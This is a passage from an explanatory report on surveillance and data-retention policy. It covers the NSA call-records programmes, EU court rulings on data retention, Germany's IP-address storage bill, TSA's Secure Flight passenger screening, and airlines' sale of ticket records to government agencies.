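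The board, which had access to classified files, found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The Review Group largely agreed and concluded that the government could readily have got the useful information with ordinary orders for particular records.

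The two bodies also doubted the value of searches that found no American contact. The Review Group pointed out that the database covered only some of the records of a few carriers, so such a result was weak evidence that no contact existed. The board questioned whether help in cases where there is no threat to the country is a good enough reason for people to accept the collection of all their calling records.

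A majority of the board also thought the programme unlawful. Section 215 let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation, but these records went to the NSA and had no connection to any particular investigation when they arrived. The government could call them relevant only by arguing that a complete set might contain something useful, which would make almost any record relevant. The orders also covered future calls, while the board read the statute as dealing with records a company already had. A separate privacy law barred carriers from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include section 215 orders.

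The Review Group and the board agreed that the NSA should stop storing the records but disagreed about what should replace the database. The Review Group preferred to have the records held by the carriers, under a legal duty to keep them if necessary, or by a private organisation. The board opposed both a retention duty and a private repository. It thought a repository would raise hard questions about liability, security and accountability for mistakes, and that investigators' existing tools for requesting particular records were enough.

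### How the USA FREEDOM Act worked

Congress mostly took a middle course. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 banned bulk collection under the business-records power and created a narrower one for call records, which worked in stages:

1. The government asked the surveillance court to approve a number, or another specific identifier, with a suspected link to international terrorism.
2. Carriers searched their own files and sent the NSA the records of that number's calls.
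3. The NSA took the numbers on the other end of those calls and sent them to the carriers, without going back to the court.
4. The carriers sent the records of those numbers' calls, and collection stopped at this second step.

The third stage was necessary because no carrier has records of the whole chain. If a suspect uses one company and his cousin uses another, the first company's records show that the suspect called his cousin but not whom the cousin called next.

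| | Bulk programme | USA FREEDOM Act programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who stored the full set of records | The NSA | The carriers |
| Trigger for sending a record | Any call | A link to a number the court had approved |
| Who approved the starting number | NSA officials | The surveillance court |
| Maximum number of steps | Three | Two |
| Approval needed to search what the NSA held | An NSA official's, for the main database | None in advance |

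The new programme still collected a great many records. In 2018, 14 orders produced 434 million records, according to the board chairman's Senate testimony, *Reauthorizing the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015* (Klein, 2019). That is an average of about 31 million per order.

Two steps from an ordinary phone would produce far fewer records. Suppose a phone makes or receives ten calls a day and its carrier has 18 months of records, or about 5,500 in total. If the suspect has been in contact with 100 numbers and each is equally busy, the second step adds about 550,000 records. Fourteen such orders would yield under 8 million, less than 2% of the real figure.

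Klein says the totals were so high because they included duplicates and numbers that businesses use for marketing. One busy marketing number would be enough to explain the gap. If a call centre that places 55,000 calls a day rings the suspect once, it becomes one of his contacts, and the second step collects about 30 million records of its calls to other people. An order could also cover more than one number, which would raise the total. So the 434 million records represent fewer than 434 million calls or people, but most of those people probably had no real connection to a suspect.

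All these records went into the NSA's own systems, so the programme moved only the full set back to the carriers. Searches of the agency's copy became much more common. The agency approved about 300 search terms for the bulk database in 2012, but in 2018 its analysts ran 164,682 terms linked to Americans against its data, according to the 2020 report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The two figures count somewhat different things, and the later searches covered a much smaller store. The board suggests that searches increased partly because nobody had to approve the later ones beforehand. Congress had given a judge control over what the agency could collect but let the agency control its own searches, although the board had criticised unapproved searches of the second database in 2014.

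### Why billing records made poor intelligence

According to the NSA's *UFA Civil Liberties and Privacy Report*, the agency built compliance safeguards into the new system and set up ways to measure how well they worked. But in mid-2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every call detail record it had acquired under the Act since 2015, because of "technical irregularities" in some of the data from carriers. It could not reliably separate the records it was entitled to keep from the rest.

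Carriers make call records to run their networks and bill their customers. An error that doesn't change the bill may go unnoticed for years, particularly when most customers pay a flat monthly price, but it can be serious for an agency tracing contacts. Suppose a carrier's file mistakenly lists a dentist's number for one of a suspect's calls. The NSA sends that number to the carriers as a contact of the suspect, and they return the records of everyone who has called the dentist's office. Those records may be accurate, but the dentist has never spoken to the suspect, so her patients are not two steps away from him and the agency has no right to their records. Because the records contain no names, an analyst is unlikely to notice the error.

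In the bulk programme, a wrong number could mislead an analyst, but it did not affect what the agency was allowed to hold, because the orders covered every call. Under the narrower power in the USA FREEDOM Act, the agency's right to collect the second set of records depended on the accuracy of the first, so a carrier's clerical error could make the government's collection unlawful.

The NSA worked hard to find and fix the faults, but they recurred, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. In early 2019 the agency suspended the programme and deleted the records it had collected since the first purge. Klein testified that the board had found no abuse and no sign that the agency had received names, addresses or locations. When it was unclear whether the agency could keep some records, it had chosen the narrower reading of its powers. He thought the evidence supported the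 agency's decision to stop the programme.

The programme had cost more than $100 million over three years. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call* (Setzer, 2020) summarises the board's findings that the programme contributed to 15 intelligence reports, at nearly $7 million a report, and that only two of them gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one, the FBI vetted a person and decided to take no further action. The other contained new information about a telephone number the authorities already knew, and led the FBI to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

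### How long carriers keep the records

Leaving records with carriers works only as long as the carriers keep them. The NSA had stored five years of calls, although its general counsel told the board in 2013 that three years would preserve most of the value. In 2015 Congress added no requirement that carriers keep records for the new programme, so the agency could ask only for what they had kept for other reasons.

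One of those reasons is an older federal rule. *Retention of telephone toll records* (1986), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a carrier that offers or bills toll service to keep records of toll calls (calls it charges for separately) for 18 months. The records must include the caller's name, address and number, the number called, and the date, time and length of the call. The rule was still in force in May 2025.

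The Review Group took the rule as a sign that a longer retention period would be feasible. But the rule's wording suits a telephone system in which customers paid for each long-distance call. Carriers must keep the records they need to provide billing information about toll calls, and a customer with unlimited calls for a fixed price may have no toll calls to bill. A carrier might still keep that customer's records for its own purposes, such as settling accounts with other carriers or detecting fraud, but it could decide for itself when to delete them.

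The NSA's power to collect call records up to two steps from a target lapsed in March 2020, along with the wider business-records power, and Congress has not renewed it. Investigators can still get a particular customer's call records from a carrier, for example with a national security letter. They can also get an order to record the numbers a phone connects with in the future. An FBI agent who finds an interesting contact can issue another letter for that person's records, so a two-step search remains possible. But the FBI has to justify the second request as well as the first, which it is unlikely to do for a call centre.

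### Was the arrangement to blame?

The argument against company-held records is that the programme's worst problems arose in the exchange of data between the carriers and the NSA. The NSA had to assemble each chain of contacts from several companies' files, which nobody had designed for that purpose. With a central database, an analyst could follow the whole chain in one place. The number of intelligence reports also fell sharply after the move, according to the board.

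But the central database had not produced much either. The Review Group considered 54 cases since 2007 in which intercepted communications had helped prevent terrorist attacks. The bulk phone programme had supplied relevant information in only a few of them, and the NSA could not say with confidence that any of the outcomes would have been different without it. Congress had replaced one programme of little proven value with another, so the change of arrangement is not the obvious explanation for the successor's poor results. The fall in reports may also have had other causes, such as a shift from telephone calls to messaging apps.

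The NSA also held data centrally in its former programme for email and other internet records, but this prevented neither unauthorised collection nor a poor return. The agency suspended the programme in 2009 after discovering that it had been collecting kinds of information the court had not authorised. It restarted collection in 2010 and let the programme expire at the end of 2011 because the results did not justify the cost.

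Weak demand for the data seems to explain the low yield better than the move to the carriers does. Investigators already had other ways to get a known suspect's call records, and the records of his contacts' contacts rarely added anything new. Leaving the records with the carriers explains more of the errors, though the law could have reduced them by making carriers check the number fields or supply the records in a standard format. Instead, carriers handed over the records as they were, and a longer retention period would only have given the NSA more unreliable records.

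## Can a government order companies to keep records on everyone?

Congress never ordered carriers to keep call records for the NSA. The European Union gave its carriers a similar order in 2006, but its highest court, the Court of Justice, struck it down in 2014. Although the records stayed with the companies, the court objected to the storage itself, because making a company keep records of someone's private life interferes with that person's rights even before any official asks to see them. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court held in *Shultz* that keeping a record was not a search.

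### The Data Retention Directive

A directive is an EU law that each member state must carry out through its own laws. The Data Retention Directive, *Directive 2006/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), followed the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005. Its preamble called retention a "necessary and effective investigative tool" in several countries.

The directive required telephone and internet companies to store who contacted whom, when, for how long, and with what kind of service and equipment. For mobile phones, they also had to store the location. They could not use the directive to keep the content of any message. Each country chose a retention period of between six months and two years, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

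If a woman in Vienna phoned a fertility clinic from the bus and then called her sister, her carrier would have stored both numbers, the time and length of each call, and the mast her phone was using, but nothing she said. The European Union allowed only "competent national authorities" to see such records, and only in specific cases. It let each country decide which authorities qualified and whether a judge had to approve access.

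### How the court struck it down

The case, *Digital Rights Ireland Ltd v Minister for Communications, Marine and Natural Resources* (2014), combined a challenge from an Irish campaign group with one from more than 11,000 people in Austria. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help. But it found a "wide-ranging and particularly serious interference" with privacy (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid*, 2014). Taken together, the records could reveal where people live, how they spend their days and whom they know. People who knew about the storage might also feel constantly watched.

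Such a serious interference had to be limited to what was strictly necessary, and the directive failed that test. It covered everyone who used a phone or the internet, including people with no connection to any crime. It did not require a court or independent body to approve access. It let companies consider cost when deciding how well to protect the records, and it did not require them to keep the records inside the EU.

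This list let governments argue that a national law with better safeguards would pass. Sweden kept its retention law, and its regulator ordered the carrier Tele2 to resume storing records after the company had stopped. Britain passed a new law allowing ministers to order companies to store records for up to 12 months, and the politician Tom Watson and others challenged it. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016) the court held that no government may make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. A government could order targeted retention, for example of records about particular groups or places, if objective evidence linked them to serious crime. A court or independent body would have to approve access, except in emergencies.

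Governments then argued that national security was different. The court partly agreed in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). A country that faces a serious present or foreseeable threat to its national security may order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited time. A court or independent body must be able to check that the threat is real.

On the same day, in *Privacy International*, the court held that EU law does not allow Britain to make carriers send records in bulk to its intelligence agencies, even for national security. A government facing a serious threat may therefore make companies keep everyone's records for a limited time, but it may not have them routinely delivered to a central database.

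Germany tried shorter periods with a 2015 law that required companies to store most traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. In the 2022 *SpaceNet* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that this was still unlawful general retention. Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled in August 2023 that the authorities could no longer apply the law.

The rulings produce the following scale.

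| What the government orders | Does EU law allow it? |
|---|---|
| Companies routinely send everyone's traffic and location data to intelligence agencies | No, even for national security |
| Companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime | No, even for serious crime |
| Companies keep everyone's traffic and location data during a serious threat to national security | Yes, for a limited time and with independent review |
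| Companies keep traffic and location data about particular groups or places | Yes, for serious crime, if objective evidence supports the choice |
| Companies preserve existing data connected with a particular serious crime | Yes, for a limited time |
| Companies keep everyone's internet addresses | Yes, for a limited time, and for any crime if they keep the addresses strictly apart from other data |
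| Companies keep customers' names and contact details | Yes, for any crime |

### Why internet addresses are different

An internet provider gives each connection a public address. A website can see the address, but usually only the provider knows which customer was using it at a given moment. If police find the address behind a fraudulent online shop, the provider's records may be their only way to learn the customer's name.

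In 2020 the court allowed general storage of these addresses, but only to fight serious crime and serious threats to public security. In 2024 it extended this to fighting any crime, in a case about a French agency that warns people who share pirated films and music. Copyright holders collect the file-sharers' addresses, and the agency asks providers for the names. The court allowed the wider storage on the condition that providers keep the addresses strictly separate from other data, so that nobody can combine them to learn details of someone's private life. It also required independent approval once repeated matches could reveal a lot about one person.

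The German federal police, the BKA, compare internet addresses to telephone numbers. The comparison holds for a single entry on its own, which shows only who had a connection at a certain time. But the police already know what somebody did from that address, such as posting an anonymous comment, and the entry links a name to that act. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), Germany's association of computer scientists, therefore opposes general storage of these records and wants them at least kept strictly separate from other data.

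The court may loosen this rule. In September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, proposed allowing general storage of all traffic and location data on similar conditions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). Providers would have to keep each category of data separate for the entire storage period. He still thought a 2022 Belgian law should fail, because it did not require this separation and let providers decide some of what to keep and for how long. The judges have yet to rule and need not follow his advice.

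Separation seems a weaker safeguard for location data, because a phone's movements over several months are revealing even without other records, while a list of temporary internet addresses is not.

The European Commission is also working on a replacement for the 2006 directive. In June 2025 it published a plan for police access to data that included an assessment of new retention rules, and it opened a public consultation. Carriers have faced differing national laws since 2014, which gives the Commission a reason to act. If the judges adopt Szpunar's reasoning, the Commission could propose much broader retention than the current rulings allow.

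### Germany's third attempt

Germany is already trying to use the exception for internet addresses. Kurmann (2026), in *Sicherheit versus Freiheit*, counts the current bill as the country's third attempt at a retention law. The cabinet adopted it in April 2026, and Bitkom, the digital industry's association, broadly welcomed it in its statement *RegE IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). The bill was still before parliament in mid-November.

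The German government's draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026), would make internet providers store each public IP address for three months, with the connection that used it and the exact start and end times. Many customers can share one address at once, so providers would also have to store the port number, which distinguishes their connections. They could not use this law to store what customers read, write or visit. They would have to keep the data separate from other customer records and delete it permanently after the three months.

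The police would send the provider an address, a time and, if necessary, a port number, and would receive only the subscriber's details, not the stored table. The authorities would then have to notify the people affected, though they could delay this to protect an investigation. The arrangement limits what one request can reveal but does little to limit the number of requests. Officials would need only an initial suspicion of a crime, serious or not, and would not need a judge's approval. According to *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a statement by the Piratenpartei, a small party that opposes the bill, the lawyer Niko Härting objected at a parliamentary hearing in October that officials could identify someone over a mere insult.

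When searching is easy, officials may search very often even if companies hold the records. German authorities made 35.11 million automated queries about telecom subscribers in 2025, which is more than one a second and double the number five years earlier. The total and the increase come from the opposition's preface to a parliamentary question reprinted in the Bundesregierung's *Rekordwerte bei der Bestandsdatenauskunft* (2026).

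The bill would also let prosecutors order a provider to preserve particular traffic data for up to three months while they work out whether they may obtain it. Opponents of general storage prefer this method, often called a quick freeze, because it affects only people connected with a particular crime. The police reply that a provider can't preserve data it has already deleted. According to slides by the BKA (2023), Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica kept address data for at most seven days, and Freenet did not keep it at all. If a fraud victim waited three weeks for a parcel before going to the police, none of these providers would still have the address data.

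### Does retention help solve crimes?

The most detailed German figures come from tips about child abuse images. Large American platforms send these to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them to the BKA. In 2022 the BKA examined about 66,000 tips and found that in roughly 24% of them the IP address was more than eight days old when the tip arrived. It calculated that providers could have traced about 85% of the cases with 14 days' storage and about 90% with 26 days', according to Piratenpartei. Extending storage from 14 to 26 days would thus have added about five percentage points, and another two months could have added at most about ten more.

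These figures support a duty to store addresses for longer than a week, but they are weak evidence for requiring three months. The government argues that the tips are not representative because they arrive automatically and quickly, while police may learn of other crimes much later. This is plausible, but the government has no comparable figures for those crimes. Härting told the hearing that the three-month period was arbitrary. Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a digital rights group, said in a submission on an earlier six-month proposal that there were no independent studies of how the length of storage affects investigations.

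The BKA also checked 1,000 criminally relevant tips by hand, according to its position paper (BKA, 2023). A document from the Landtag Niedersachsen, a state parliament, reports the results of what appears to be the same analysis. Investigators could trace the IP address to a connection in 41% of cases. In about 34%, the provider had already deleted the data, and in another 24% the trace failed for other reasons, such as a missing port number. Longer storage alone would have helped only in the cases where the data had been deleted.

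A failed trace doesn't always end an investigation, because some platforms also supply a phone number or an email address. The BKA's president, Holger Münch, has said that investigators can already identify a suspect from 75% of leads and that he expects three months' storage to raise this to 95%, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. The 95% figure is a forecast from the agency that wants the power. Identifying a suspect also doesn't guarantee a conviction, since the person who pays for a connection may not be the one who used it.

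Researchers at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law compared crime figures before and after March 2010, when the German Constitutional Court struck down the country's first retention law. They found no sign that the police solved fewer crimes without retention. But they had figures for only a short period after the ruling, and retained data matters in a small share of cases, so a real effect could easily fail to show up in national clearance rates. Investigators also told them about individual cases that had failed.

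The German government can't supply this missing evidence. Its bill assumes that state authorities will make about 11,500 extra requests a year, a 20% increase, but doesn't estimate how many will lead to charges. The bill states that new criminal cases would rise by 0.02% if every extra request led to a court case, but its own figures give about 2%, which would still be an upper limit. According to Piratenpartei, the government has also rejected both an independent evaluation and an expiry date for the storage duty. That is hard to defend, because the law's first few years would supply the missing evidence.

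Prosecutors have a better argument from individual cases. Elaine O'Hara disappeared near Dublin in August 2012, and a walker's dog found her remains almost 13 months later. Police used stored phone records to help link an architect, Graham Dwyer, to phones involved in her murder, and a jury convicted him in 2015. Irish law made carriers keep telephone records for two years. If carriers had deleted records after one year, those from the day she disappeared would have been gone by the time her remains were found. Targeted retention probably wouldn't have preserved them, because nobody had a reason to watch Dwyer beforehand.

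Dwyer challenged the Irish law, and in 2022 the EU court confirmed that even a crime as serious as murder does not justify keeping everyone's records. Ireland's Supreme Court nevertheless upheld his conviction in 2024. The case shows that the European rule can leave police without useful records in a murder investigation. In the EU court's view, that usefulness can't by itself justify storing the movements of millions of people who will never be suspects.

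### Australia's two-year rule

Since October 2015, Australia has required telephone and internet companies to keep records for two years, covering much the same details as the EU directive did. The companies must encrypt the records, and they don't have to keep the content of messages or a history of the websites customers visit.

Police forces and the domestic security agency can generally authorise their own requests without a judge. They need a warrant to identify a journalist's source, but in 2017 the federal police admitted that an officer had obtained a journalist's call records without one. In 2020 a parliamentary committee reviewed the scheme and recommended keeping the two-year period but tightening the rules on access.

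The Australian scheme would fail the EU court's test because it covers everyone and exists mainly to fight ordinary crime. Australia has no national bill of rights that would let its courts apply a similar test, so it is largely up to Parliament whether companies must keep these records.

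## Why did the US government take over the screening of air passengers?

The most sensitive records in the disputes over telephone data were the public's, but in airport security the government also had to protect its secret list of suspected terrorists. Until 2009, it gave parts of the list to American airlines, which compared them with their bookings. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency in charge of airport security, then took over the comparison, and airlines now send the TSA details of everyone who flies.

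### How airlines checked names

In the early 1990s, airlines began checking passengers against lists the FBI compiled. From April 2002, the TSA required domestic airlines to use two lists. People on the No Fly List may not board, while those on the Selectee List may fly after a more thorough search. Both lists come from a larger database of known and suspected terrorists, which held 237,615 records in January 2005, according to the DHS Privacy Office's *Report Assessing the Impact of the Automatic Selectee and No Fly Lists* (2006).

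TSA generally posted new lists on a secure website every day. In the 24 hours before a flight, each airline compared the names in its reservations with the lists. If a name matched, staff at the ticket counter checked the passenger's identity document. If a second detail such as the date of birth matched, they alerted the authorities or marked the passenger for a search.

The hard part was recognising a name in a different form. A man listed as John Robert Smith might book as Robert Smith or J.R. Smith, and a letter-for-letter comparison would miss him. TSA expected airlines to look for similar names, but until April 2008 it didn't tell them which variations to try. For GAO's *Aviation Security* (2008), auditors interviewed 14 airlines that together had carried about 70% of domestic passengers in 2005. Some checked many more variations than others, and some checked none, so one airline might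 stop a passenger whom another would let through.

Airlines also had a commercial reason to limit the number of name variations they checked. Each extra variation produced more possible matches, and every passenger who was a possible match had to go to the ticket counter. Twelve of the 14 airlines told GAO that large numbers of matches could mean longer queues for all passengers. TD Bank had a similar reason to switch off its monitoring rules.

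From 2005 to 2007, TSA recorded several cases in which airlines allowed people on the No Fly List to board international flights. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, usually discovered these mistakes when it ran its own check. But airlines sent CBP the passenger list only after take-off, so some planes had to divert. Domestic flights had no second check, and nobody knows how many listed people flew on them.

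TSA's inspections produced much more favorable results. In fiscal 2007, TSA inspected airlines' use of the lists 1,145 times and found them compliant in 99% of cases. But it recorded a test of whether the airline could match a name in only 61 of those inspections. At an airport, an inspector might just ask check-in staff to show that they had the current lists. When TSA tested similar names in a special inspection in January 2008, it found deficiencies and soon set a minimum standard for the name variations that airlines had to try.

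Airlines also stopped the wrong people. In 2004 the ACLU pointed to reports that Senator Ted Kennedy and Congressman John Lewis had been unable to board their planes because their names appeared on a list. Other travellers complained to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, of long delays and separation from their families. One alleged that officers asked whether he knew anyone at his mosque who hated Americans.

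Some mistakes of this kind are unavoidable. The DHS Privacy Office calculated that with 1.8 million passengers a day, a system that was right 99.9% of the time would make 1,800 errors daily. Accepting looser matches to catch more terrorists also flags more innocent people. The best way to reduce both kinds of error is to compare more details, such as full names and dates of birth, but TSA did not even require airlines to collect a full name at booking.

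### The names that airlines never saw

The government also left some terrorists and suspects off the lists because it was worried about sharing intelligence with private firms and foreign countries, according to the 9/11 Commission's *What to Do?* (2004), a chapter of the official inquiry's report on the 2001 attacks. That worry was reasonable, since the rules applied to 72 domestic airlines in fiscal 2007, and a terrorist group with a contact at any one of them might have learned which of its members could still fly. The commission recommended that TSA do the matching itself, using the government's larger set of watchlists, and that airlines supply the passenger data.

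The strongest argument for the takeover is that airlines could not check passengers against names that the government was unwilling to show them. TSA could make airlines' methods more consistent by setting a common standard, as it eventually did, but that would not have solved this problem. Nor would adding name variations to the lists, which TSA considered but feared would overwhelm some airlines' systems.

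Airlines ran a program called CAPPS, which selected passengers for extra checks based on how they travelled. On 11 September 2001 it selected more than half of the 19 hijackers, but only their checked luggage received extra screening. In March 2003 TSA began working on a successor, CAPPS II, which would have moved this work into the government and given passengers risk scores.

TSA needed real passenger data to test CAPPS II. Privacy concerns delayed its efforts to get the data from airlines, and the project was behind schedule by early 2004 as a result, according to GAO. GAO also warned that the programme might expand beyond its original purpose, and that a terrorist could defeat it by using someone else's identity. TSA dropped the project in August 2004.

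Later that year Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which required the government to take over the matching. TSA had already begun a replacement, Secure Flight, but took more than four years to put it into use. In February 2006 GAO told Congress that Secure Flight was at risk of failure too, and TSA suspended it for almost a year to rethink its plans. TSA published the final rule, *Secure Flight Program* (2008), in October 2008. It took over matching for the first flights in January 2009 and finished moving domestic and foreign airlines to the system in November 2010.

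### How Secure Flight works

GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014) describes the process:

1. The airline collects the passenger's full name, date of birth and gender, and sends them to TSA with the itinerary, a booking reference and any passport details it has.
2. TSA's computers compare these details with the watchlists and pick out possible matches.
3. The system removes people on the Cleared List, who have shown TSA that they are not the person on a watchlist. They have to give a special number when they book. In February 2014 the list had 135,094 entries.
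4. Analysts review the possible matches that remain, sometimes using classified sources.
5. TSA sends the airline one of four answers. The passenger can have quicker screening, standard screening or a more thorough search, or may not board at all.

The airline can't issue a boarding pass until TSA returns a result. If TSA can't rule out a match to the No Fly List, the passenger has to go to the airline's staff at the airport, who check her identity document and send TSA corrected details or phone its analysts. The airline learns each passenger's result but never sees the list. A suspect can still learn something about his own status by buying a ticket, but he can no longer bribe an airline employee to find out about his associates.

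If a passenger matches no watchlist, TSA must delete the result within seven days. It can keep a potential match for seven years, even if the passenger only shares a name with a suspect. It can keep a confirmed match for 99 years. Secure Flight is unusual for a central database because it receives a record of nearly every airline passenger in the country but soon deletes most of them.

Running the system centrally also made it easy to add new lists. On 25 December 2009 a man who was not in the database of suspected terrorists tried to blow up a plane bound for the United States. TSA responded by writing rules, based on current intelligence, that describe risky passengers. CBP applies the rules to its own data on international travellers and gives TSA a list of people to search. In April 2011 TSA also began checking passengers against nearly all the records in the terrorist database that had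 a full name and date of birth and met the standard of reasonable suspicion. This brought screening much closer to what the 9/11 Commission had wanted, and TSA did not have to send airlines any more names.

Not all the additions concerned terrorism. Since about June 2009 the system has also stopped people with dangerous infectious diseases from boarding. In 2011 TSA began using it to find low-risk travellers who could go through security faster, and by October 2013 TSA was giving risk scores to passengers generally for this purpose. Risk scores had been one of the controversial parts of CAPPS II. In 2014 TSA could also use the scores to select people for extra searches, but it told GAO that it had no immediate plans to do so. GAO had warned in 2004 that the system's purpose might expand, and it did, although many passengers have benefited through shorter queues.

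### What TSA measured and what it didn't

In fiscal years 2012 and 2013, Secure Flight's computers flagged roughly one domestic passenger in 1,000 as a possible match. After analysts reviewed these matches, between 0.0015% and 0.0026% of passengers were still wrongly matched to the No Fly or Selectee List when they arrived at the airport. With 1.8 million passengers a day, that would be between 27 and 47 people a day. TSA's target was 0.03%, more than ten times the actual rate.

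This figure leaves out innocent people whom TSA wrongly matched to its newer lists. TSA also had no regular measure of how many listed people the system missed, which is the more dangerous error. Officials told GAO that measuring misses in real time was difficult, but TSA could have regularly run tests like those it used while developing the system, with made-up passengers and a made-up watchlist.

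When GAO asked TSA for a list of the matching errors it knew about, the agency took more than six months to compile one, and the list was incomplete. The department agreed to improve its measures and records of errors. There is no good evidence on how much better Secure Flight was than the airlines at catching listed people, because nobody had properly measured the airlines' misses either. The clearer gains were that every airline's passengers now went through the same check and that TSA could use names it had been unwilling to share.

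TSA still depends on airlines for passenger data. In 2012, between 2% and 3% of airline submissions lacked a full name, date of birth or gender. Passengers can also give a false name and show a forged document to match. A watchlist system can catch them only if checkpoint staff spot the forgery. GAO found that these staff sometimes failed to carry out Secure Flight's instructions even for passengers the system had identified correctly.

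TSA reported that it deleted all the records due for deletion in both years. It did not measure how well it handled other agencies' requests for the data before it was deleted. In separate testimony, GAO (2014) found that TSA had no comprehensive way of tracking decisions that affected passengers' privacy. A short retention period limits how much data officials can misuse, but someone still has to check what they do with it during the seven days.

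### When the government's list is the bigger secret

The US government handles a similar problem with banks in the opposite way. Under section 314(a), it sends suspects' names to the banks instead of collecting the banks' customer lists. This exposes the names to many bank employees, but the government sends out only a few thousand a year.

The terrorist database had hundreds of thousands of records, and airlines needed an up-to-date list every day. TSA needed fairly little passenger data, since a name, a date of birth and a flight reveal much less than a bank account. Matching tends to move to the government when its list is more secret than the firms' data. Speed also mattered, because a bank has two weeks to answer FinCEN but an airline needs an answer before the passenger boards.

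The same reasoning applies to companies that rent out computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls on chips, publishes a list of restricted foreign companies. A provider can check its customers against that list without telling the government who they are. If officials also had a classified list of suspected front companies, they would probably want to get the customers' names and check them against it themselves.

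### Booking files for border agencies

Secure Flight needs only a few facts about each traveller, but border agencies collect much more about people on international flights. They want the passenger name record, the booking file that an airline keeps on a traveller to sell tickets and run its flights. The file can show who paid, how to contact them, who else is on the booking and where everyone is sitting. A request for a wheelchair or a kosher meal may also hint at someone's health or religion.

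A 2012 agreement between the European Union and the United States lists 19 types of data that airlines flying between them must send to DHS, including payment details, baggage and general remarks. The department may keep the files in an active database for five years, with names masked after the first six months. It may then keep them for up to ten more years in a dormant database that fewer officials can use, after which it must make them anonymous.

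A similar agreement with Canada, signed in 2014, would have allowed storage for five years. The European Parliament asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whether the agreement was lawful. In *Opinion 1/15* (2017), the court answered that the EU could not conclude it in its existing form. The court did accept that airlines could send Canada the files of all their passengers, although it had rejected general storage of phone records to fight crime. It reasoned that every country checks the people who cross its borders and that the files help officials find risky travellers they don't already know about.

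The court was stricter about how Canada uses and keeps the data after a passenger arrives. Suppose a woman flies from Paris to Montreal, stays for two weeks and goes home. Canada may analyse her file before she lands and keep it during her visit. To use it again while she is there, officials need a new reason and, except in urgent cases, approval from a court or an independent body. Once she has left, Canada must delete the file unless there is objective evidence that she may still pose a risk of terrorism or serious crime, in which case it may keep the file for five years. The court also objected to sending sensitive data, such as information about religion or health, without a much stronger justification.

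In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the court applied similar reasoning to the EU's own system. A 2016 directive makes airlines send booking files to a special unit in each member state, and these units could keep everyone's files for five years. The court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. After six months, a country may keep only the files of passengers with an objective connection to terrorism or serious crime. It may collect files on every flight within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise, it must limit collection on those flights to particular routes or airports.

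The EU and Canada signed a revised agreement in October 2024, more than seven years after the court rejected the first one. The American agreement predates both rulings and is very hard to reconcile with them, because it allows passengers' data to be stored for 15 years even when nobody suspects them of anything.

These rulings allow bulk transfers at the border because the files are used for a particular check, and tie storage to that purpose. Secure Flight's seven-day limit follows much the same principle. But neither limit affects the airline industry's own copies.

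### The ticket records that airlines sold

The Airlines Reporting Corporation (ARC) handles payments between American travel agencies and hundreds of airlines, so it has records of the tickets those agencies issue. Major airlines, including American, United and Delta, own it. Through its Travel Intelligence Program, ARC sold government agencies access to a searchable archive of these records. 404 Media's *Airlines Sell 5 Billion Plane Ticket Records to the Government* reports that the archive drew on more than 270 airlines and 12,800 travel agencies, and that ARC's customers included the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

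Figures for the size of the archive vary, but ICE contract documents described by Truthout's *Airlines Collect Passenger Data and Sell It to ICE, Other Federal Agencies* put it at over one billion records covering 39 months of past and future travel. The records showed when and where people flew and which credit card they used. An official could search for a person directly, without asking an airline or a judge. Buying data this way lets an agency avoid the legal process it would need to demand the same records.

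The sales also made TSA's deletion rule less useful to passengers. If someone booked a domestic flight through a travel agency, TSA would delete the Secure Flight record within a week, but the FBI could still have found the trip in ARC's archive long afterwards. Individual airlines held the original bookings, but ARC, which they jointly owned, had combined enough of them to give the government much of what a central database would have provided.

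The IRS's warrantless searches of the archive became public in November 2025. On 17 November, lawmakers from both parties demanded an immediate end to the sales in a letter to the heads of nine airlines, published by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2025). ARC replied the next day that it was closing the programme that year, according to The Record's *Airline data broker to stop selling individuals’ travel records to government agencies*.

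ARC's chief executive wrote that the company had already decided the programme no longer fitted its main purpose of serving the travel industry, and that it had told its customers on 12 November (404 Media, *Airlines Will Shut Down Program That Sold Your Flights Records to Government*, 2025). The decision followed months of critical press coverage and pressure from Congress, but it was a business decision and created no legal barrier to another company selling similar records.

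## Why did the US build a central register of company owners and then give most of it up?

The TSA could build Secure Flight from details that airlines already collected, but nobody had a complete set of records on who owned American companies. People form a company by filing a document with a state, and states generally don't ask who the beneficial owners are. So in 2021 Congress ordered most companies to report their owners to FinCEN. FinCEN had received about 15 million reports by March 2025, when the Treasury exempted every American company. The Treasury now plans to delete those reports.

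### Why bank records were not enough

A 2016 FinCEN rule requires banks to identify the beneficial owners of their business customers. Each bank keeps the names in its own files, so the rule mostly helps investigators who already know where a company banks.

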